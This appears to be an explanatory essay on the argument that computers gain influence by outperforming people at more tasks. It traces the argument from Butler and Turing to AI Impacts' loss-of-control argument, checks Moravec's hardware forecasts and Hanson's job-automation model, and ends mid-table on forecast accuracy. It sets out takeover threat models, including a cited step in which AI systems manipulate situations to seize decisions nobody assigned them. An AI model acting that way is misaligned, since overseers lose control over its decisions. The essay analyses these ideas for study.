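# The Argument That Computers Gain Influence by Outperforming People at More and More Tasks

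## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The trajectory argument is the claim that computers will keep overtaking people at new kinds of tasks and will gain influence over society as they do. It sets no date and does not depend on a single machine that can do everything. A chess program, a translation service and a storm-forecasting model can each add to the trend, even though they have little in common. Versions of the argument go back to 1863, long before the electronic computer, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) still use it.

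The reasoning has three premises:

1. Superiority spreads: computers come to do better than people at more and more kinds of task.
2. People hand over the tasks that machines do better.
3. The tasks that people hand over carry influence, and people find that influence hard to take back.

The conclusion is that computers gain influence over how people live.

That conclusion has a weak form, in which machines gain influence, and a strong form, in which they come to make most of the decisions that matter. If software planned every journey and sorted every parcel while people kept control of courts, elections and hiring, only the weak form would be true. For the strong form to be true, machines would also have to outperform people at the most important decisions, and people would have to hand those decisions over and stop checking the results.

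The argument relies on four terms. A machine has superiority in a task when it does the task better than nearly all people on an agreed measure. For example, a pocket calculator has superiority in long division, where the measure is correct answers per minute. People can easily agree on a measure for arithmetic or chess, but much less easily for the translation of a poem.

A task category is a kind of work or decision that one can judge separately. Driving includes several categories, such as choosing a route, keeping to the lane, parking, and noticing a child who is about to run into the road. A machine may be excellent at choosing routes but poor at noticing children.

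Handover happens when people let a machine do a task or make a decision that they used to handle themselves. A driver who follows a phone's spoken directions instead of reading a map has handed over the choice of route but still steers the car.

Influence is the degree to which machine outputs determine what people do, see or receive. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and no employee reviews the decision, the software's output determines the outcome. The software has less influence if it does the same calculation but gives the score to a loan officer, who then decides independently.

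### Why it needs no intelligence explosion

The trajectory argument is different from the idea of an intelligence explosion, though the two are easy to confuse. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use that term for a fairly rapid move from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The usual mechanism is self-improvement, in which a machine that is good at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. The trajectory argument includes no such loop, and its three premises could all hold even if human engineers made every improvement themselves, at any speed.

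This difference determines which objections apply. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a philosophical working paper, disputes that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people, arguing that the idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If that criticism is right, machines will surpass people more slowly, but this would not refute the trajectory argument. If it is wrong, machines might surpass people at many kinds of task at once, but people would still have to decide whether to hand over those tasks, unless the machines simply took them.

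Several writers have described the slow version. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (written largely in 2014), expects a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps. He observes that almost all past advances in AI were small, and that limits on computing power hold back even an ideal algorithm. He still expects that machines will eventually think too fast for people to keep up. He gives automated share trading as an early example, in which human traders kept the more complex work.

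In MIT Technology Review's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested an even longer timescale, in which displacement could take centuries. Jobs differ enormously in how much computing power they require, so even an exponential rise in computing power may bring only a few more jobs within reach at each step. Cities, professions and firms could keep their structure throughout, with machines taking over the roles people used to fill.

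A similar contrast appears in work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes sudden catastrophes caused by advanced AI from a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. The trajectory argument also involves a gradual build-up, but its more modest conclusion is that machines could gain a great deal of influence without any catastrophe.

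### From Butler's letter to a numbered argument

The English writer Samuel Butler made the case on 13 June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He was writing about levers, watches, steam engines and the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, rather than computers. He compared the rapid development of machines with the slow progress of animals and plants and concluded that people were creating their own successors. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them," he wrote, and he thought the outcome was "simply a question of time".

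In the letter, Butler reasoned mainly from people's growing dependence on machines, writing that every day more men spent their working lives tending or building them. He said little about machines being better than people at particular tasks. He also suggested that this dependence could grow without anyone planning it, because people breed better machines by preferring the useful ones, and he thought this did for machines what natural selection does for animals. Machines depended on people too, since they could not yet reproduce without human help. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought they would probably be better off.

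The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler added that if readers found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. This is the premise that influence is hard to take back, but the proof is poor. Being unable to give something up shows dependence on it, but doesn't show who makes the decisions. A modern city can't do without its drains, for example, but the drains don't govern it. It is also unclear how literally Butler meant any of this. He signed the letter "Cellarius", and it grew into part of his satirical novel *Erewhon*. In a later preface to the novel, he recalled that he had followed the letter with a second article that treated machines from a different point of view.

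Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took the idea from the novel *Erewhon* and applied it to computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) told listeners, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred them to the novel.

The sentence is more guarded in context, because Turing had first asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility. His "therefore" follows from the claim that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This reasoning is closer to an intelligence explosion than to the gradual, daily change Butler described, and it does not involve people choosing to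 hand anything over. Turing also thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In another broadcast that year, he said the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

The missing step appears in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who carried out a long bombing campaign in the United States. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in an essay for Wired (2000). Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more of their decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones", without people voluntarily surrendering power or machines seizing it. As society grew more complex, people would drift into such dependence that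 they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. The passage connects superiority, handover and lock-in, but it is a conjecture, and it doesn't address the possibility that people may disagree about which results are better.

By then the premise that superiority spreads had acquired a technical defence in the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts from computer speed. The numbered version came later. Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set it out in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a wiki entry from a research group that studies the future of AI. It has five steps:

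1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions therefore probably go to AI systems, where competence matters.
3. AI systems can often take further decisions that nobody assigned to them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future outside human control is bad by human values.

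AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains a four-step version that omits the step about manipulation. This shorter version is closer to the trajectory argument, which doesn't require machines to have aims of their own. A separate argument on the same list covers machines that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare. Unlike the trajectory argument, both versions end with the judgement that a loss of human control would turn out badly.

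Grace also allows the machines' advantage to be that they are cheaper or faster, as well as that they think better. This makes the argument much broader, because it then covers a machine that does a job slightly worse than a person but may well get the job at a hundredth of the price. If only quality counted, that machine would not be superior, and the argument would not cover any influence it gained.

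AI Impacts lists the AI researcher Paul Christiano among the argument's probable supporters. He wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. This is the strong form of the argument, and it anticipates the later theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them in many small steps. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* illustrates the argument with the coronation of Henry VI. A child king holds official power but struggles to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent than he is. The comparison fits some machines badly, because a route planner lacks the ambitions that royal advisers had. Grace also records the objection that owning far superior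 software has not generally left people powerless.

### A formula for keeping the premises apart

A simple formula makes it easier to see what each premise contributes. It is a bookkeeping aid for the reader and not a result from the literature:

Influence = the sum, over all task categories, of w × a × c

Here w is how much of daily life depends on the task, a is the share of the task that people have handed over to machines, and c is how far the machine's output takes effect without human review. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If the values of w add up to 1, total influence also ranges from 0, where machines decide nothing, to 1, where they decide everything. The formula has no term for machines' superiority, which can add to influence only by leading people to raise a or c.

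In a hypothetical society, daily life depends on three categories of task, and machines are better than people at all of them.

| Task category | w | a | c | w × a × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking school examinations | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Reading medical scans | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Choosing routes for drivers | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.144 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.158 |

Schools in this society leave nearly all marking to teachers, so a is close to zero. Hospitals run most scans through the machine, but a doctor rereads almost every one and makes a new decision, so c is close to zero. Exams and scans make up four-fifths of daily life by weight but supply less than a tenth of the machines' influence.

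If the hospitals then cut back their second readings until c for scans reaches 0.50, the contribution from scans rises from 0.009 to 0.225 and the total rises to 0.374, although the machine reads scans no better than before. If schools also hand over 90 percent of their marking, the total reaches 0.612. The strong form would then have come true, if "most decisions that matter" means more than half of the total weight.

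The formula is crude because nobody can measure w with any precision, and adding up categories misses cases in which one machine's output becomes another's input. Review is also a matter of degree. If a tired reviewer approves everything, c stays high, whatever the rules require.

Two publications give some support for treating a and c as separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay about AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than a consequence of growing capability. A developer can build a very able agent that stops to ask permission. Users also choose how much autonomy to allow. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, including the company's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude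 Code work with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, as The Decoder reported, and people allowed it more freedom as they gained experience. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. The company sells the agent and has an interest in that conclusion, but the approval rates record what users did.

A medical pilot in Utah raises c on a published schedule. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that software from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October 2026. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month. Under this plan, the software's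 outputs gain influence even if the software does not improve. The weight w is small because the pilot covers only eight creams, gels and similar skin treatments.

Nolla promotes its app as cheaper than seeing a dermatologist, rather than as better care. The app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine on their own should have to meet the same very high standards as people, and that he did not think they could.

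## Why machines were expected to overtake people in more tasks

The first premise, that superiority spreads from one kind of task to the next, has two main justifications. One is that, according to the theory of computing, a single programmable machine can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out, so engineers do not have to invent a new machine for every task. The other is the falling price of computing power, which Hans Moravec used in 1998 to estimate when a cheap computer would match a human brain.

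### One machine for many procedures

Most machines do one job, and a different job requires designing another machine. A programmer can give a digital computer a new job by replacing its instructions, without changing the hardware. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explains how this works by comparing the machine to a "human computer", which then meant a clerk who did calculations by following fixed rules from a book. The digital computer has a store that holds both the numbers the clerk would write on paper and the rules, which are coded as instructions. Another unit carries out single operations, such as addition, and a control takes the instructions in order, as the clerk would.

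Turing then extended the idea from clerks to other machines. He considered "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights up in one position. A small table describes this machine completely, because it gives the next position for every combination of wheel and lever. A computer that holds the table can work out what the wheel will do and print the same results. A computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can do this for any discrete-state machine, a property Turing called universality.

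Universality removes an obstacle to the trajectory argument because a computer does not need a new kind of mechanism for each new task. A computer that can sort invoices but cannot yet play chess needs a program, and perhaps more memory and speed.

The property has limits. Mathematicians, including Turing, had proved that for any given computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, such as certain questions about what another machine will eventually do. Turing replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of similar limits. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a lecture for BBC radio, he pointed out a limit that matters more in practice. A computer can replace any rival calculating machine but cannot replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope, so even if a computer could decide where to dig, someone would still have to build the machine that digs.

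Universality also concerns only what a computer can do with enough time and memory. A program that took a century to choose a chess move would still meet this standard, but it would be too slow to win a timed game. Expecting machines to outperform people therefore requires a further reason to think they will do the tasks well, quickly and cheaply.

### Turing's child machine

People can do many things without being able to list the steps. Almost anyone can follow a conversation, for example, but nobody could write down all the rules for doing so. If programmers had to write out every procedure in full, universality would be of little use for such tasks.

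Turing thought that writing a program by hand to imitate a person in a typed conversation would take so long that a faster method seemed desirable. He guessed that the computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits, or bits, of storage, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000), if they discarded nothing.

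Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He divided an adult mind into its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and many "blank sheets", so that the initial state would be fairly easy to program. Teaching would supply the rest and take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter can find the cause of a weakness and choose a change that might fix it.

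Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat an action after a reward and less likely to after a punishment. Turing saw that this method alone would be very slow, because each signal carries so little information. A pupil who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a real success.

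Learning greatly extends the argument from universality, because computers could acquire skills that no person can spell out. Turing observed that a teacher may know very little about what happens inside the machine and still be able to train it. The machine needs a teacher or a test to distinguish good answers from bad ones, rather than a written procedure. This is easy to provide for arithmetic and chess, but much harder for advice on how to bring up a child, where the results take twenty years to appear and people disagree about which results are good.

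### What the step assumes about the brain

Universality applies to machines of a certain type, so Turing could extend it to human thought only by assuming that the brain is a machine of that type. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he listed the assumptions that a critic could reasonably challenge: that the brain is a sort of machine, that calculation can in principle predict its behaviour, and that the computer has enough storage and speed to do the calculation. Turing mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had rejected the second assumption, arguing that quantum mechanics makes such predictions impossible even in theory.

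A related objection is that the nervous system works continuously rather than in discrete steps. A slight error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. Turing answered with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer cannot predict exactly which value the analyser will give for π, but it can choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities. Someone who saw only the answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

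The argument does not require machines to copy the human brain. A machine outperforms people if it produces better output, even if it works in an entirely different way. The brain still matters as evidence that a physical object of modest size can do these tasks. Someone who believes that thinking depends on something non-physical will not accept that evidence, but if a computer later did one of these tasks well, they would still have to explain how.

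The weakest part of the case was that the necessary program did not yet exist. Turing compared the problem to writing about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. He conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments. His best point was that people who insisted a machine would never do some particular thing were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were small and built for narrow purposes. That is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it doesn't help predict when a machine will succeed.

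### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Turing thought that programming was the main difficulty and that computers probably did not need to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. By contrast, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get access to faster computers.

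He began with computer vision, his own field, and measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line. At 100 MIPS, it could follow a road, and at 10,000 MIPS it could find solid objects in a cluttered scene. To estimate what a whole brain would need, he looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program already did, and chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. The calculation goes as follows:

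1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image.
2. It does this about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 1,000 × 100,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

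Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons, not for a simulation of every neuron. He allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 million megabytes in total.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one. Deep Blue's special chips therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, roughly one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, so he took the close contest between the two as support for the estimate.

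This is weak support, because nobody had measured what share of his brain power Kasparov used for chess. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing to win, a share of one third would have seemed just as plausible.

The last step of the retina calculation is also uncertain. Moravec scaled up by size, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million). Scaling by neurons gives 1 million MIPS for the brain, a hundred times less than his estimate, and would mean that Deep Blue had three times the computing power of a human brain. Size may be the better guide because it accounts for the wiring between neurons. If computing power doubles every one to two years, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by only about 7 to 13 years.

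### The $1,000 threshold and the rising flood

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within about ten years. He did not think this would produce machines with human abilities, because a supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars and its owners had better uses for it than work any person could do. He expected machines to begin competing with people when a "brain" cost about $1,000.

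Hans Moravec used the history of computer prices to estimate when suitable machines would appear. The power of computers had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

A reader can check the date from Moravec's figures. He estimated that a typical AI program in 1998 had 500 MIPS of computing power available. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings.

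| If power doubles every | 100 million MIPS arrives in about |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2024 |
| 24 months | 2033 |

The forecast therefore did not need the fast pace of the late 1990s to continue.

Moravec also had to explain why fifty years of AI research had produced so little, and he blamed a lack of computing power. In his book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), he described how AI laboratories went from $10 million computers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so their programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Chess was the main visible exception. Computer companies lent their best machines to run chess programs for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily throughout. This supports Moravec's explanation, but chess also has exact rules and a clear winner, which make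 progress easier on any hardware.

In 1998, Hans Moravec compared the progress of computers to water slowly flooding a landscape of human skills, where higher land stands for tasks that are harder for computers. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, which had begun to flood half a century earlier. Chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, which the water was just reaching. The highest peaks are movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people. Most people find these easy, and this mismatch between what is hard for computers and what is hard for people is now known as Moravec's paradox. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048.

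The picture combines the two justifications. The water can reach every part of the landscape because computers are universal, and it keeps rising because hardware gets cheaper. The picture also rests on the large assumption that a single quantity determines which tasks machines can do.

### What $1,000 buys now

The hardware part of the forecast is easy to test. Graphics cards, which manufacturers designed for video games, now also run AI programs on home computers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lists its RTX 5080 card at 56.3 trillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers and its RTX 5090 at 104.8 trillion. If each calculation counts as one instruction, these figures equal about 56 million and 105 million MIPS. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* gives their launch prices in January 2025 as $999 and $1,999.

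In 2025, $1,000 bought a little more than half of Moravec's target, and $2,000 bought all of it. The result looks better for him after adjusting for inflation. According to *Minneapolis/St. Paul, Minnesota prices*, a page that uses official price data, goods that cost $100 in that region in 1998 cost $193.81 in 2025. His $1,000 was therefore worth about $1,940 in 2025 dollars, close to the price of the faster card.

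| | Moravec's target | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in millions of MIPS | 100 | 56 | 105 |
| Memory, in megabytes | 100 million | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Price in 2025 dollars | about 1,940 | 999 | 1,999 |

Prices have since gone up. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* lists the slower card at $1,666 on 17 August 2026, and that price excludes the rest of the computer. Even so, Moravec's forecast of speed, made 27 years in advance, was right to within about a factor of two.

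The comparison is generous to Moravec because a graphics card reaches its top speed only when thousands of small processors do similar work at the same moment. Moravec himself distinguished specialized from general-purpose computing power in Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of 3 million MIPS while its general-purpose processors reached only 1,000 MIPS. The comparison is also too strict in another respect. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that AI developers usually train their models with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. With 4-bit numbers, the RTX 5080 can do about 900 trillion calculations a second, nine times the target.

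The forecast was wrong about memory. Moravec expected computers to keep about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS, as they had for decades. The RTX 5090 has about 3,000 times less memory than he thought a brain needed, and the RTX 5080 about 6,000 times less. Owners can add disks, but programs run much more slowly when they have to fetch data from them. It is unclear how much the shortfall matters, because estimates of the brain's storage vary widely. In 1950, Turing quoted estimates from 10 billion bits to a million billion. Moravec's figure is near the top of that range. Turing preferred the bottom, and both cards have more memory than that.

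The price of computing has also fallen more slowly than it did in the late 1990s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in nearly six.

### What the calculation leaves out

Robin Hanson objected that artificial intelligence "takes software, not just hardware", as quoted by the business news site Quartz. Buying an RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 therefore did not give the buyer a machine with human abilities. Quartz also pointed out that computers had long had the processing power of a honeybee's brain. A computer that powerful cannot find flowers and return to the hive without a suitable program.

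Better software can improve a computer's performance without better hardware. Language models are programs that learn from text and can answer questions. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that fit on one top gaming graphics card. Two of them have about 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, scored 74 percent. The newer model does more calculation per question because it reasons at length before answering, but it does not need a bigger card.

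Falling prices also supported this expectation. The price of using a language model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. With computing power per dollar growing 49 percent a year, cheaper chips would account for only about a twofold fall over that period. The rest must have had other causes, such as more efficient software, smaller models and sellers accepting lower profits. However, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) caution in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models, so scores alone can give a distorted impression of what a dollar buys.

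Moravec's calculation also leaves out training data, although his essay describes how important it can be. One of his examples of progress, the 1992 speech recognition program Sphinx II, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Faster processors could not have replaced those recordings. Where examples are scarce, as with repairs to a unique machine, a computer may have enough processing power but too little data to learn from.

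Moravec distinguished the cost of training a program from the cost of running it. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the learning once and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. His $1,000 threshold covers only the copy, not the training. Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models, trained at someone else's expense, that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

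Moravec thought that AI would have to wait for computing to become affordable, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. But a trained model can serve millions of people, so it can repay a far larger investment. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Over the same period, chip performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times, so most of the growth in computing for AI came from higher spending. Moravec had used shrinking budgets to explain why AI stood still for thirty years, but his forecast of the timing did not allow for budgets that grew much faster than chips improved.

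### Why faster hardware may bring a steady takeover

Hanson expected computers to take over jobs slowly because jobs differ so much in the computing power they require. In his simple model of this, from the post *Lognormal Jobs* on his blog Overcoming Bias, each tenfold increase in affordable computing power lets computers do only one more portion of the range of jobs.

Suppose the easiest task needs one unit of computing power and the hardest needs a trillion, a range of 12 powers of ten. Suppose also that the tasks are spread evenly, with as many between 1 and 10 units as between 10 and 100, and that affordable power grows tenfold every five years. Every five years, machines can then do another twelfth of the tasks, or about 8 percent. After 25 years, affordable power has risen 100,000-fold and machines can do 42 percent of the tasks. After 60 years, they can do all of them.

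The length of the process depends on the pace of improvement. If computing power per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's estimate for chips, the takeover would take about 69 years. If the cost of every task fell as fast as the price of using language models did between 2023 and 2025, it would take less than 25 years.

Hanson (2015) based his case for an even spread on history. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of a book by the software engineer Martin Ford, he argued that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. He saw no reason to expect a large clump of vulnerable jobs just ahead. But he also wrote there that he would like to see a time series of past displacement, so his "steady" rate was more an impression than a measurement.

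The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since estimated that, historically, about 2 percent of the tasks not yet automated have become automated each year. That is nearly 10 percent of the remaining tasks every five years, which is close to the 8 percent in the example. But at a constant 2 percent, fewer tasks are automated each year as fewer remain, so after 60 years machines would do about 70 percent of the tasks rather than all of them, as in the example. The estimate is tentative, since Jones and Tonetti obtained it with an AI research tool, ChatGPT Deep Research, and plan to improve on it.

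Hanson also used the steady pace to estimate how long the process would take. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole process would take two to four centuries. He acknowledged that the survey was small and informal, and the estimate assumes that the pace never changes. Some areas have since moved much faster. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 31 percent in June 2023 to 87 percent in July 2025.

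Steady progress in the past does not reliably predict steady progress in the future if the tasks are not spread evenly. In response to Hanson, Econlib's blog post *Race Against the Machine* (2011) objected that the bottom of a long S-shaped curve can look like a straight line for quite a while before it bends upwards. Hanson's own assumption of a lognormal distribution produces such a curve, because the powers of ten follow a bell curve, with few tasks at either end and many in the middle. The table compares the even spread with a bell curve centred on the middle of the same range, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten.

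| Years | New tasks within reach, even spread | New tasks within reach, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| 5–10 | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 10–15 | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 15–20 | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 20–25 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| 25–30 | 8.3% | 19.1% |

Both columns reach about half of all tasks after 30 years. With the bell curve, though, machines take over less than 7 percent of the tasks in the first 15 years and another 43 percent in the next 15.

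Hanson accepted that jobs might clump together in difficulty, causing bursts and lulls in automation. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that they would clump at the difficult end if harder jobs tend to be more valuable. Hanson replied that jobs vary widely in what they demand, and that he saw no reason for many of them to lie just at the limit of human ability. Moravec's landscape suggests a possible reason. He wrote that people live on the mountaintops and only a few work in the lowlands. If most jobs require seeing, moving about and dealing with other people, many of them could come within reach of machines at about the same time.

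Software can also cause a burst. In Hanson's model, each job has a fixed computing requirement, but a better method lowers that requirement, possibly for many jobs at once. In the example with 12 powers of ten, a new method that cut the computing power needed for every task by a factor of a thousand would immediately bring a quarter of all tasks within reach of existing hardware.

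## Which forecasts of machine ability came true, and when

Forecasters have predicted when computers would gain particular abilities since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The most famous early forecasts were decades too early. Recent forecasts have often been too late, especially in mathematics, where AI solved problems in 2026 that researchers had not expected it to solve until about 2050.

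### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of AI research, wrote a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and a journal published in 1958. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
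4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the reasoning behind Simon and Newell's forecasts. Computers had so far handled "well-structured" problems, which have a numerical goal and a known method of solution. Simon and Newell observed that most executive decisions are different. A manager who drafts a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. They believed they had learned to program computers to handle such problems too, using heuristics, rules of thumb that often find an answer but do not guarantee one. Their evidence was a handful of programs. One found proofs of theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were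 still very few.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It had taken forty years instead of ten.

When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. By a stricter standard, the date might be May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The theorem therefore came 29 or 59 years later than predicted.

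Nobody can say when the music prediction came true, because critics have no common standard. Simon mentioned in the talk that a competent judge had found the Illinois music aesthetically interesting, so a lenient reader could say the prediction was already true when he made it.

The fourth prediction failed, but it concerned psychologists' choices rather than machine ability. Even if a program predicted human behaviour very well, most psychologists might go on writing their theories in ordinary prose.

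In a 1998 email exchange, published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, since each prediction had a ten-year deadline. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he had made a much bolder prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The deadline passed in 1985, and in 2026 there is still plenty of work that machines cannot do.

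Other people at the time were more cautious. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, and most thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away. Confident forecasts that fail make better stories than cautious ones, so the famous examples probably make early forecasters look worse than they were.

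### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid some of this selection because they record many people's answers to the same list of tasks before anyone knows the results. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 about 32 milestones. Each milestone went to a random group of respondents, usually 30 to 50 people. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, and others gave the chance of success by certain years. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent, meaning the group thought the milestone was as likely to come after that date as before it.

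Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

The table compares forecasts from both surveys with Simon's.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Reached | Machines were |
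|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years late |
| Important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 years late |
| Music that critics admire | 1957 | 1967 | no agreed date | – |
| Most psychological theories as programs | 1957 | 1967 | not reached | at least 59 years late |
| Any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | not reached | at least 41 years late |
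| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | about 1 year early |
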